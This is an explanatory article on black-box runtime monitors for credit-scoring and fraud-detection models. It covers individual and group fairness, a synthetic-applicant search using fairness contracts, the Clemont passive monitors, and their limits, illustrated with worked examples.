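# Black-box monitoring of individual AI decisions in lending and fraud detection

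## What a monitor can do with inputs and outputs alone

Black-box monitoring means checking an AI system's decisions using only the data that go in and the answers that come out. Lenders use AI systems to score credit applicants, banks and card companies use them to pick out payments that look like fraud, and public agencies use them to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent. These institutions make far more decisions than their staff could examine one by one. A black-box monitor is a separate program that runs alongside the AI system and picks out individual decisions for a person to investigate. It has no access to the system's code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or internal states. Below, *decision system* means the AI model being monitored, which turns data about a person or a payment into a score or a verdict.

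### From data to a refusal

A credit score predicts one person's behaviour from the records of many others. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes how SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit information, produces its scores. According to the judgment, SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics who behaved in a certain way, and predicts that the person will behave similarly. The result is a probability, for instance that the person will repay a loan. A lender then needs a rule for turning that probability into an action, and the simplest is a threshold.

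In an invented example, simpler than real lending, a lender's decision system scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender approves those who score at least 60. One applicant's file contains only income, debt ratio (the share of income that already goes to debts) and years in the job. The system gives this applicant 54, so the lender refuses the loan. It is realistic for a low score to lead so directly to refusal. In the SCHUFA dispute, the law firm TLT notes, a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

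Fraud detection has the same parts as lending, but a high score leads to an investigation. *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal for automating card-fraud investigations, describes the usual routine. A payment receives a risk score, and if the score passes a threshold, an analyst gathers evidence by hand. The findings usually go back into the system as new rules or training data. A *fraud flag* is the output that marks a payment, account or claim as suspected fraud. Ordinary details can trigger one. In an attack charted in *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025), the first two fraudulent payments were flagged because of a short gap between purchases, a technical glitch and an unusual hour. The amounts did not help reveal the fraud at that stage, since such attacks tend to start with small payments.

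The bank decides separately what to do with a high score. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, compares rules for alerting analysts, whose time is limited, and for blocking transfers before they settle. When the simulated score was noisiest, the best of these rules was to let everything through. A bad outcome can therefore come from a poor score or from a poor rule applied to a decent score, so it matters whether a monitor receives the score or only the decision. A monitor that receives only "refused" cannot tell whether our applicant scored 54 or 12.

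### Why outsiders, and often the lender, cannot look inside

The woman in the SCHUFA case, whom the court calls OQ, tried to find out how the company had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers make the actual decisions. The lender could not have filled the gap: as the German court that referred the case pointed out, a lender that receives such a score does not have the explanation. (OQ complained to the regulator in 2018, so none of this describes SCHUFA's practice today.)

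The problem is wider than credit agencies. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) observe that people who own a device seldom own the software that runs it, and that intellectual-property rights bar them from taking it apart. Banks are increasingly in this position. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, published a survey of AI in British finance. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among systems the firms class as highly material, the share was 53%, compared with 35% in 2024. A Chinese news report on the same survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances. Only about 100 firms completed the full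 questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. The figures cover all types of AI, so they give no separate rate for credit or fraud models. The regulators also caution against direct comparison with earlier years.

Building the model in-house removes the legal obstacle but leaves a technical one. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), says that deep learning and large language models are often difficult to explain, and that the available explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. A bank may therefore have all of the model's weights and still be unable to explain in plain words why someone scored 54.

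If Cen and Alur (2024) are right in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, having only inputs and outputs limits oversight less than one might think. They consider auditor access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture, and the trained model itself. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so inspecting the data and procedure gives hints about a system but no firm conclusions. Running the trained model gives evidence about that specific model. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect every component. They accept that an auditor can't learn from such a test what the designers intended or how carefully they worked.

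### Checking decisions as they happen

*Runtime monitoring* means checking a system's decisions as it makes them in real use. Most checks on decision systems happen before release, on test data.

The diesel emissions scandal is the standard warning against relying on a test alone. Regulators checked exhaust emissions with a single, precisely defined driving cycle. As Biewer and colleagues recount, that made it trivial to write software that recognised the test and switched off the emission cleaning everywhere else. Even without cheating, a lender's model can perform differently in use than in testing because next year's applicants differ from the people in the test data.

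Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, write that a test before release would ideally establish that no two similar inputs, out of all possible inputs, ever get very different outputs. They regard that as unattainable in practice, partly because any system that sorts cases into classes has to switch from one answer to another somewhere. They instead check whether any two similar inputs got dissimilar outputs among the decisions the system has actually made. One such pair proves that the system fails the general requirement too, but a record without one doesn't prove that the system meets it, because such a pair may not have come up yet.

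The weaker check is useful for two reasons. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, models trained with leading methods for making outputs robust did better in use than ordinary ones, but still produced a considerable number of violations. They also report that methods for proving a network robust usually fail beyond about 1,000 neurons. Their monitors worked with networks of more than 350 million parameters, because they use only inputs and outputs and so aren't affected by the size of the model.

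Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show that guidelines for banks on managing model risk already include both kinds of check, validation by people independent of the model's developers and monitoring once the model is in service. Practice seems to lag behind. DIGIT reports that 94% of the British firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

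### Recording real cases or submitting made-up ones

A *passive monitor* records only the real cases that pass through the decision system. For the applicant who scored 54, it can search the record for the scores of people with a similar income, debt ratio and time in the job. A *querying monitor* also submits made-up cases, called *synthetic applicants*, and records the outputs. It can resubmit that applicant's file with one more year in the job and check whether the score changes.

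*Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, gives the main argument for querying a system with synthetic applicants. Showing that the system treats someone unfairly may require comparing them with a person who has very specific properties, and such a person may never have applied. The drawback is that a synthetic applicant may combine values that no real person has, and unfairness towards someone who could not exist is of little practical interest. A passive monitor doesn't have this problem, because every case in its record comes from a real applicant.

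A passive monitor needs a complete log of each input exactly as the decision system received it, each output, and the order in which they came. To compare individual decisions, it must also keep all of them, as Gupta and colleagues point out, which means storing the financial details of everyone who ever applied. A monitor that tracks only approval rates can keep running counts and discard the files, but it needs a record of which group each person belongs to, which the application form may not include. To track error rates, it also needs data on what happened after each decision, and the lender never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

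A querying monitor doesn't need the archive, but it does need a working connection to the same version of the decision system that made the real decision, and permission to send as many trial cases as its search requires. The lender also has to keep the trial cases out of its real records. Querying is harder when the lender buys in scores. If an agency computes the score from its own files on a named person, the lender can't request a score for an invented person unless the agency opens a test channel. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum be able to run queries of their own choice. New York City's rules on auditing hiring software, their case study, instead require auditors to use recorded decisions, and allow test data only where the records are too few for a statistically significant result.

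### Three things "anomalous" can mean

Monitors look for anomalous decisions, and the word covers three findings that call for different responses.

An anomaly can be an unusual input. For example, an applicant may have a very high income, a very high debt ratio and two weeks in the job, a combination the lender has hardly ever seen. The anomaly is in the applicant's circumstances, and the decision may still be good, although the system had few similar cases to learn from. Fraud detection relies heavily on unusual inputs, such as a payment made at an odd hour or a short gap between purchases. A fraud flag therefore often marks an anomaly in the payment already, and the monitor has to check whether something is wrong with the flag itself.

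A decision can also look wrong because it is inconsistent with another, even if neither file is unusual. Suppose the records contain an applicant nearly identical to the one who scored 54, but with a score of 66. Comparing the two applies the idea of *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people be treated similarly. To do this, a monitor needs a *distance function*, a rule that gives a number for how different two inputs, or two outputs, are. The result depends heavily on which outputs the monitor compares. Applicants who score 59 and 60 get opposite verdicts, so a monitor that reads only verdicts will register a contradiction, while one that reads scores will find a difference of one point.

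Finally, the stream of decisions as a whole can shift. For example, approvals might drop from 70% to 55% within a week, or a gap might open between men and women. The standard for the second case is *group fairness*, which requires similar approval or error rates across groups. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) presents monitors that estimate how fair a bank's lending has been so far, updating after every decision, without access to the bank's model. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a tool that issues a warning when such a rate or gap crosses a limit set by the user. They tried it on the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025 and found that the automated share of German-language decisions often fell below 80% and came close to 100% at weekends. This pattern doesn't show which decisions, if any, were faulty.

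An anomalous decision can be correct. Baum and colleagues stress that there may be a good reason to treat two similar cases differently, so they would not let a monitor overrule decisions by itself. The reverse case, a wrong decision that looks normal, is worse. Suppose a fault in the lender's software enters zero years in the job for everyone who is self-employed, and the system refuses nearly all of them, month after month. Many of these refusals are wrong, but none looks unusual, because the files resemble many earlier ones, similar applicants get similar scores, and the approval rate holds steady. A monitor that compared the self-employed with employees would detect the gap, but only if someone had thought to track that group.

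### Alarms and the person who receives them

An *alarm* is the monitor's signal that a decision should be investigated. The *reviewer* is the person who investigates the decision and can overturn it. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a sound decision, and a *miss* is a faulty decision that raised no alarm.

In fraud detection, these terms describe how well the monitor judges the decision system, whereas bank staff usually use them for how well the system judges payments. If the system flags an honest payment, the bank would call that a false positive. For the monitor, that flag is a faulty decision, so the monitor should raise an alarm, and failing to do so is a miss. An alarm can also be false when it correctly reports a difference, such as the twelve-point difference from the near-twin with 66, if the reviewer finds a good reason for the difference.

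A lender discovers false alarms when someone investigates them, but to learn how much its monitor misses, it has to have reviewers check some decisions that raised no alarm. Baum and colleagues worry that a reviewer may take the absence of an alarm as proof that the system was fair. In their example, a university employee oversees automated scores for doctoral applicants, each computed from three data points. She rejects everyone below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score. Without a monitor, she has to check every case by hand.

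A reviewer given the refusal at 54 would want to know whether the applicant's income, debt ratio and years in the job are correct. She would also want to know whether a slightly different applicant would have reached 60, whether similar applicants reached it last year, and whether the lender has recently begun refusing more of them. She would ask which of the three facts left the applicant six points short, and whether that fact is relevant to repaying a loan. If she disagrees with the score, she has to decide how far to trust her own judgement over it.

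## A monitor that searches for similar applicants scored differently

A reviewer could check whether a slightly different applicant would have reached 60 by inventing a few files and submitting them. She might manage this by hand with three facts per file, but with forty she needs a program to choose which files to try. Biewer and colleagues designed one in 2023, and Baum and colleagues, the same group minus one member, described it again in 2024. For each real applicant, their querying monitor searches for a synthetic applicant with a similar file and a very different score, and gives the reviewer the worst pair it has found.

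The method comes from research on hidden functions in software, such as those behind the diesel emissions scandal. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2016) proposed a test for diesel software. If a drive stays within a "reasonable distance" of the standard test, the emissions should stay within a reasonable distance of the expected ones.

### The Lipschitz condition

For people, the corresponding idea is individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it its standard mathematical form. One of their examples was a credit card company that used data on visitors' browsing to decide which cards to show them, which could steer members of minorities towards worse offers. In their model, a classifier gives each person a probability for each outcome, and the *Lipschitz condition* limits how far two people's probabilities may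 differ:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y, M(x) is the set of probabilities that x receives, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. In the simplest version, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. A lender with a fixed cut-off breaches the condition whenever two similar applicants fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, because one is certain to be approved and the other certain to be rejected. Giving everyone the same chance would meet the condition, but it wouldn't help the lender choose between applicants. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that meets the condition with the smallest loss to the lender.

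Biewer and colleagues restate the condition for a system that gives each file one fixed score. The gap between two scores must not exceed a constant L times the distance between the two files. With L = 100, the scores of two files that are 0.1 apart may differ by up to ten points.

Biewer and colleagues have three objections to using this limit on a running system. One is that the allowed difference in scores grows in direct proportion to the distance between two applicants, with L as the multiplier. They illustrate the problem with an invented hiring system that adds up subscores for five marks. One subscore jumps slightly once an applicant's skill mark reaches about 0.2, so an applicant just above that point gets 0.53 in total and one just below gets 0.50. They regard this difference as normal, but the two applicants are only 0.0045 apart, so L has to be at least about 6.7 to allow it.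 In a modified version of the system, two applicants who are 0.0313 apart get 0.67 and 0.49. They consider this gap of 0.18 unfair, but L = 6.7 permits a gap of up to 0.21 at that distance, so no single value of L can allow the first difference and forbid the second.

The condition also covers every input the system could accept, including files that describe nobody. Even for plausible people, Biewer and colleagues call unfairness towards someone who hasn't applied a threat and not necessarily a harm yet. The complaint about files that describe nobody applies more to their restatement of the condition than to the original, because Dwork and colleagues assumed a set of real individuals and expressly set aside the "potentially huge set of all possible encodings".

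Finally, the condition requires too many comparisons. To clear one applicant, a monitor might have to compare her file with every other possible file. Even with only the three facts our lender uses, there are about 16 million possible files if income is recorded in steps of €100 up to €200,000, the debt ratio in whole percentages up to 100%, and time in the job in half-years up to 40 years.

### The fairness contract

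Biewer and colleagues keep the comparison but let the limit take any shape. Their *fairness contract* has three parts: a distance function for inputs, a distance function for outputs, and a function f that turns the distance between two files into the largest permitted gap between their scores. A system satisfies the contract for a set of real applicants if, for each of them and for every other file the system could accept,

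output distance ≤ f(input distance)

If f(d) = L × d and every possible file counts as a real applicant, this reduces to the Lipschitz condition. The contract should not depend on who applies, because a contract tailored to particular applicants could itself introduce unfairness.

For the hiring system, Biewer and colleagues suggest an f that is steep for very small distances and flatter beyond them. It permits a gap of about 0.037 between the two applicants on either side of the small jump, who differ by 0.03, and about 0.126 between the two who differ by 0.18, so it distinguishes the two cases. But it permits a gap of 0.081 at a distance of exactly 0.01 and only about 0.041 just beyond that, so two people who are slightly less alike have to get more similar scores. Biewer and colleagues offer this f only as an illustration, but the flaw shows how easily a hand-made limit goes wrong.

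The contract protects only people who have applied, so there are far fewer people to check. But it still requires comparing each of them with every possible file, so the monitor searches for the worst comparison it can find in a limited time.

### How the search works

Suppose our lender measures the distance d between two files by adding three numbers: the difference in years in the job divided by 10, the difference in income divided by €20,000, and the difference in debt ratio divided by 20 percentage points. The distance between two outputs is the gap in points, and the allowed gap is f(d) = 5 + 20d. Two nearly identical applicants may then differ by about 5 points, and each additional year of difference in time in the job allows 2 more.

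The *fairness score* F of a pair is the permitted gap minus the actual gap:

F = f(input distance) − output distance

A negative F means that the two scores differ by more than the contract allows, so the monitor searches for the lowest F it can find. It starts from the applicant's own file, for which F = f(0) = 5. A proposal scheme then creates a new synthetic applicant, usually by making a small change to the current one. The decision system scores the new file, and the monitor computes F and records the pair if F is the lowest so far.

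Next the monitor chooses whether to continue from the new file or return to the previous one. If the new file has a lower F, the monitor always continues from it. If F has risen, it does so with probability exp(−β × rise), where β is a setting and a higher β makes the monitor less likely to accept a rise. With β = 1, the probability is 37% for a rise of 1 and less than 1% for a rise of 5. The monitor repeats this cycle until a time limit, then returns the recorded pair.

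For the applicant who scored 54, an invented run might go like this:

| Change to the applicant's file | Score | Distance | Permitted gap | Actual gap | F | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Starts here |
| €2,000 more income | 55 | 0.1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | Goes back (63% chance) |
| Half a year more in the job | 54 | 0.05 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Continues from here (37% chance) |
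| One year more in the job | 71 | 0.1 | 7 | 17 | −10 | Continues and records the pair |
| Two years more in the job | 72 | 0.2 | 9 | 18 | −9 | Keeps the earlier pair on record |

The half-year step raises F and leaves the score at 54, but it brings the search right up to the point where the system's scores jump. A search that accepted only steps that lower F, and changed the time in the job by at most half a year per step, would have stayed on the applicant's own file and missed the jump.

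The search depends on receiving scores. If the lender's system returned only verdicts, the output distance would be zero for every file that was also refused. F would then depend only on the input distance, and the search would keep moving back towards the applicant's own file, with no indication of which files might be approved.

To make results comparable between applicants, the monitor divides F by the permitted gap. This *normalised score* lies between 0 and 1 for pairs that comply and is negative for pairs that don't. Here it is −10/7, or about −1.43. A normalised score of −n means that the actual gap is n + 1 times the permitted one, so the actual gap of 17 points is about 2.43 times the permitted 7.

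The monitor divides F by the permitted gap only after the search has ended, which can affect which pair the reviewer gets. Suppose €200 more income would have taken the applicant to 68. At a distance of 0.01, the contract permits a gap of 5.2 points and the actual gap is 14, so F is −8.8 and the normalised score is about −1.69. This breach is worse relative to the limit, and a reviewer would probably find it harder to excuse than the one involving a whole year in the job. The monitor would still return the other pair, because its F is lower, at −10.

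### What the score proves

A negative score proves that the system breaches the contract, because the contract requires every comparison to comply and the monitor has found one that doesn't. Anyone with access to the system can confirm this without trusting the search, by resubmitting the two files and comparing the scores. The proof holds only if the system always gives the same file the same score, as the definition requires.

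The pair proves a breach of this contract, which is a narrower finding than unfairness. The jump may reflect a real difference, if borrowers default much more often before their third year in a job. The reviewer has to find out whether they do, and the pair at least gives her a place to start.

A positive score proves nothing about the files the search didn't try. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no sampling approach can guarantee this kind of fairness. A search with 3,000 proposals, the limit Biewer and colleagues set in their diesel experiments, would cover less than 0.02% of our lender's 16 million possible files. A well-guided search does much better than blind sampling, but how much better depends on the proposal scheme and on how the system's scores vary between files, which outsiders don't know.

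A search that finds no breach does not show how far the applicant is from unfair treatment, although Baum and colleagues suggest it does. The lowest F found is only an upper limit on the lowest F there is, as Biewer and colleagues recognise in the part of their paper on cars. The normalised score can mislead even more. If our lender's system had no jump, the search might never find anything below its starting value of 5, and would return the pair it began with, the applicant and her own file. Dividing 5 by the permitted gap of 5 gives a normalised score of 1, which is supposed to mean as fair as possible but here reflects only that a file gets the same score as itself.

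### Three alarms among 4,096 applicants

Biewer and colleagues use an invented case of doctoral admissions to show what a reviewer might do with such pairs. Each applicant's score is based on the rank of their last university, their grade average and a test result. Unica, the employee who oversees the scores, receives negative fairness scores for three of 4,096 applicants.

Alexa has a low score and is heading for rejection. Her synthetic counterpart has the same grades and test result, comes from the university immediately below hers in the ranking, and scores high enough to stay in. The monitor supplies all of this. Unica then looks into the two universities and learns that mostly people of colour attend Alexa's, which isn't true of the other one. The monitor had no data on race, so the suspicion of racial discrimination rests on Unica's own research. (How far a differing pair can reveal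 the reason for a decision is a separate problem.)

John has an average score, and his counterpart has a much lower one. A pair like this doesn't show which score is wrong, so Unica reads John's file. He comes from an infamous online university, has a grade average of 1.8 and scored 13% on the test, and she rejects him. Without the alarm, John would have reached the next round. A fairness monitor can therefore hurt the applicant it flags. Eugene has a top score, and his counterpart has only an average one. Unica suspects that the system overrated Eugene, but he would have passed anyway, so she changes nothing.

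In this story, every alarm leads to a real finding, and there are few enough alarms for one person to investigate properly. The authors chose those numbers, so the story isn't evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms. They say that if alarms were frequent, Unica should have the system taken out of use until someone has explained them, and that it might then return only for some groups of applicants. They also suggest keeping a log of the results. If alarms clustered among women, for example, that would indicate a problem even if neither the system nor Unica had ever received data on applicants' sex.

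### Who decides what counts as similar

Choosing a distance function means deciding which differences between people should matter. If the function ignores postcodes, two applicants who differ only in postcode count as identical, and their scores can differ by at most 5 points under our lender's contract. The same contract allows a large gap between their scores if the function gives postcodes a lot of weight.

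Small choices, such as how to scale years in a job, can decide whether the monitor raises an alarm. In our example, one more year in the job took the score from 54 to 71, and the lender divided years by 10. With the same decision system and the same two files, dividing by 2 would have given a distance of 0.5, a permitted gap of 15 and a normalised score of only −0.13. If the lender had not divided years at all, the permitted gap would have been 25 and the pair would have passed.

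The scale of the distances also matters. In their hiring example, Biewer and colleagues scale distances so that the two most different applicants possible are exactly 1 apart. With our f, this would allow any two people's scores to differ by at most 25 points. The applicant who scored 54 would then breach the limit when compared with any file that scores 80 or more, including those of people with ten times her income. The monitor would raise an alarm for almost everyone, and the reviewer would mostly see comparisons with people who obviously deserve a different score.

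Dwork and colleagues say that obtaining a suitable distance function is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They argue that institutions already use such measures, such as credit scores. This doesn't help a lender much, because if the decision system produces the credit score, measuring similarity by that score would check the system against itself. They also suggest a more promising approach, which is to ask a panel of experts how similar selected pairs of people are and extend the answers to everyone else. They think machine learning could do part of this work within one social group, but that comparing people across groups may require human insight.

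*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) endorses the aim of having outsiders impose the measure but asks how anyone would arrive at one. It mentions a human arbiter as an alternative.

Biewer and colleagues call the choice of contract an open research problem. They say that no default exists and that the possible uses are too diverse for them to make recommendations. They also say that those with the power to enforce good contracts, such as public authorities and certifiers, have a moral duty to do so. In lending, this enforcement seems to be the central issue, because nothing in the method prevents a lender that writes its own contract from making f so generous that the monitor never flags a decision.

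### Applicants who could not exist

Searches of this kind easily produce unrealistic applicants. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier programs for generating discriminatory test cases that violate real-world constraints, such as a loan to a ten-year-old. Such cases can misrepresent a model's fairness because they will rarely occur in use.

Biewer and colleagues accept the risk because they would rather compare an applicant with too many files than too few. A competent reviewer will usually notice an implausible counterpart, but she can't notice an unfair case that the monitor never showed her. This argument is surely right for a ten-year-old borrower, but it is less convincing for a file with forty entries that are each ordinary, in a combination that no real person has.

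Another difficulty is that the monitor returns only the worst pair. Models may well behave erratically on files unlike any in their training data, so a search for extreme gaps will tend to find such files. If the reviewer dismisses the pair as absurd, she never sees a plausible breach that ranked second. Returning several pairs would help, as would a proposal scheme limited to realistic files.

Xiao and colleagues show one way to test a black box with realistic files. They train a generator, a neural network that learns to produce records resembling real ones, and have the model under test classify its output. They use the classifications to estimate where, among the realistic records, approval turns into refusal. They then create cases near that border and check whether changing only a protected attribute, such as gender or race, changes the decision. Their method found on average about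 nine times as many discriminatory cases as six other methods, and the cases were closer to real data. The test is narrower than the monitor's because the two files in a pair may differ only in protected attributes, and they designed it for use before deployment. It also requires a sample of real records, which a lender has but an outside auditor may not.

### Unfairness that the search cannot find

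Baum and colleagues distinguish five places where unfairness can arise: the world, the input data, the system, the reviewer's reading of the output, and the reviewer's final decision. Their monitor covers only the system. It compares applicants' files, which can misrepresent the people they describe. If an applicant has been in her job for six years but a clerk typed two, the monitor looks for applicants similar to the incorrect record and may well find nothing wrong.

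The monitor also misses disadvantages that the file records correctly. Suppose an applicant earns less because employers discriminated against her. The system gives her the same low score as everyone else with her income, so the contract holds. Biewer and colleagues class their method as "bias transforming", a term from legal scholarship for fairness measures that don't accept existing bias as a neutral starting point. That label seems to fit only if the people who write the distance function correct for such disadvantages. Dwork and colleagues describe how to do this by adjusting the distances so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the rest. The monitor would then raise alarms about score gaps that it would otherwise accept, provided the files contain enough information to identify each applicant's group.

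A system can also treat someone unfairly when the outcome isn't unfair. Biewer and colleagues imagine a job applicant who has forged their diploma and whom the system marks down because of their age. Rejecting this applicant isn't unfair, but marking them down for their age is, and the system may do the same to another applicant of that age whose diploma is genuine.

The authors also expect problems with how people use the results. They ask designers not to let the absence of a warning look like proof of fairness, which is difficult as long as the display includes a score of 1. They would also consider restricting applicants' access to the results, since the synthetic file amounts to instructions for getting a better score. Our applicant would learn that claiming one more year in the job gets her the loan. But the restriction would also withhold information that could help an honest applicant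 contest the refusal.

### From the toy example to real decisions

Biewer and colleagues describe their example as a toy and don't claim that the monitor is ready for real use. In 2023 they were working on an implementation that could run alongside a real system. The journal version of their paper was out by April 2024, according to Saarland University's *New Journal Article Published* (2024). That same month, the restatement by Baum and colleagues, which uses the same invented admissions case, was on the programme of a symposium on software checking in Luxembourg. No trial of the monitor on real lending, hiring or admissions decisions appears to have followed.

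The search technique has at least been run on data from real cars. Biewer and colleagues recorded six drives in two Audi A6 diesels, built a simple predictor of nitrogen oxide emissions from the recordings, and let the search vary the speeds of the official test drive. For the older car, it found a drive with predicted emissions of 182 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 86 in the standard test, which was 8 milligrams more than their contract allowed. For the newer car, 100 separate searches found no breach. They left testing these drives in a real car for later, so the car itself may not breach the contract. The contract was also much easier to write than one that compares people would be, because the distance between two speeds is just the difference between them.

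Cost could be another obstacle. Each proposal requires one query to the decision system, so 3,000 proposals for each of the 4,096 doctoral applicants would take more than 12 million queries. A lender with its own small model could probably run that many, but a lender that pays an outside supplier for each score could not afford them.

The closest later tool, FairMon, is a working program with public code. But Baumeister and colleagues built it to track rates across groups in recorded decisions, and it doesn't search for synthetic applicants. There is also no evidence yet on whether reviewers decide better when they see a counterpart. Biewer and colleagues planned to study this by having people make hiring decisions with and without the monitor.

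## Monitors that compare decisions with past ones and track rates

A lender that can't send trial cases to its decision system can still compare real applicants with one another. Gupta and colleagues built Clemont, a set of passive monitors that check each new decision against all the earlier ones. Other passive monitors track how often the system approves people from each group, rather than comparing pairs of individuals.

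### Similar applicants with different verdicts

Clemont checks a property that Gupta and colleagues call *runtime input-output robustness*. A record of decisions has this property if, for every two decisions in it,

if input distance ≤ ε, then output distance ≤ δ

Here ε is the radius within which two applicants count as similar, and δ is the largest difference in output that the lender will tolerate between them. This limit is the same at every distance within the radius, whereas in the fairness contract it grows with distance. Two applicants just outside the radius may get any outputs. Once a record contains a violation, later decisions can't repair it.

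Suppose our lender's monitor divides income by €200,000, the debt ratio by 100 percentage points and time in the job by 40 years, so that each feature runs from 0 to 1. It takes the largest of the three differences between two applicants as the distance and uses a radius of 0.05, which corresponds to €10,000, five percentage points or two years. The applicant who scored 54 earns €51,000, has a debt ratio of 38% and has been in her job for two years. In the spring, the lender approved someone who earned €55,000, had a debt ratio of 34% and had also been in the job for two years. The differences are 0.02, 0.04 and 0, so the distance is within the radius, and the monitor raises an alarm because the two decisions differ. An approved applicant with her income and time in the job but a debt ratio of 32% would not have triggered an alarm, because the difference of 0.06 exceeds the radius.

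Along with the alarm, the reviewer receives a *witness set* of every past case that was similar to the new one but had a dissimilar output. All of these cases involve real people, not synthetic applicants.

The alarm doesn't show which decision is wrong. Perhaps the lender was right to refuse her and should have refused the other applicant too. Both decisions may be sound if four points of debt make a real difference to the risk. The definition also treats the decision system as an unchanging rule. If the lender tightened its policy between spring and autumn, a spring approval and an autumn refusal can conflict without either being a mistake, so the log should record which version of the system made each decision.

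The monitor always flags the later decision, even if the earlier one was wrong. If a lender wrongly refuses someone in January and approves a nearly identical applicant in June, the monitor flags the June approval, and the reviewer has to reopen the January case.

The size of the witness set offers a clue about which decision is odd. Suppose the lender refuses a new applicant, and 40 past applicants lie within the radius. The refusal looks odd if the lender approved 39 of them, but if it approved only one, that approval looks odd. Clemont returns only the conflicting cases, so a reviewer who receives three of them can't tell whether three or three hundred similar applicants got the same decision as the new one. A second search, for the cases that agree, would supply that number.

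### Searching the record

The monitor has to finish its search before the next application arrives. Gupta and colleagues show that this task is a version of *fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search*, the well-studied problem of finding every point in a collection that lies within a set distance of a new point. They define the distance between two decisions as the distance between the applicants if the verdicts differ, and as infinite if the verdicts agree. Every past decision within the radius therefore conflicts with the new one. For a refused applicant, the monitor in effect searches only among the people the lender approved.

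*Brute-force search* compares the new case with every stored case. Its running time grows with the number of stored decisions multiplied by the number of features, so it becomes slow for a very long record. An index can speed up the search. For example, a k-d tree splits the records by one feature after another, so a search can skip whole groups of people whose incomes are much higher than the new applicant's. However, most such indexes don't support adding new records, and rebuilding one after every decision would take far too much computation.

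Clemont gets around this with two memories. It puts new decisions in a short-term memory, which it searches by brute force, and keeps older ones in an indexed long-term memory. When the short-term memory reaches a set size, say 1,000 decisions, the monitor moves its contents to the long-term memory and rebuilds the index. A larger limit means fewer rebuilds but longer brute-force searches.

Gupta and colleagues also designed a two-level search that needs no rebuilding. It cuts each feature into intervals as wide as the radius, so that every applicant falls into a box. Our applicant's box covers incomes from €50,000 to €60,000, debt ratios from 35% to 40% and two to four years in the job. A *binary decision diagram*, a compact data structure that engineers use to verify hardware and software, stores which boxes past applicants have occupied. For each new applicant, the monitor looks up her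 box and the adjacent ones, with three possible results:

- All of these boxes are empty. There is no conflict, and the search is over. Gupta and colleagues expect this to be the most common case.
- Only her own box is occupied. Everyone in it must be within the radius, so the monitor can report them without calculating any distances.
- An adjacent box is occupied. The people in it may or may not be close enough, so the monitor calculates the exact distances by brute force, but only for the people in these few boxes.

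The approved applicant with a debt ratio of 34% falls into an adjacent box and is 0.04 away. Someone with a ratio of 31% would fall into the same box but be 0.07 away, so the second level would discard that case. Three features give only 27 boxes to look up, but 15 numerical features give more than 14 million, so it helps that the diagram can handle them together. The method works only when distance is defined as the largest difference in any single feature.

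In a speed test on 10.5 million records with made-up verdicts, the two-level search was fastest when the records had few features and the radius was large. Most lenders probably don't need it. On the much smaller data sets that Gupta and colleagues used for individual fairness, brute force was either the fastest method or within a hundredth of a millisecond of the fastest.

### How often decisions conflict

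Those data sets are standard in fairness research. The German credit data describe 1,000 borrowers, the Adult data contain about 48,800 US census records that researchers use to predict high incomes, and the COMPAS data cover about 6,200 criminal defendants. For each data set, Gupta and colleagues took two ordinary models from earlier research and two counterparts trained to be fair. These are small research models, so the COMPAS row doesn't describe the commercial risk tool of that name. The radius was 0.16. The percentages give the share of decisions that conflicted with at least one earlier decision, and the times are for brute-force search.

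| Data | First ordinary model | Its fairness-trained counterpart | Second ordinary model | Its fairness-trained counterpart | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.31 ms |
| Adult | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% | 0.69 ms |
| COMPAS | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% | 0.31 ms |

These monitors are fast enough to run on laptops with 8 GB of memory, but they could raise too many alarms to be practical. Although fairness training reduced conflicts wherever there were any, one fairness-trained model still had conflicts in 40.6% of its decisions on the COMPAS data. That is about 2,500 alarms, more than a reviewer could investigate carefully.

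Gupta and colleagues say that their monitors always give correct answers by design, which is true in the sense that every reported pair meets their definition of a conflict. That doesn't mean 2,500 decisions were faulty, because a radius of 0.16 is wide. On our lender's scales, it would treat two people as similar even if their incomes differed by €32,000 and their time in the job by six years.

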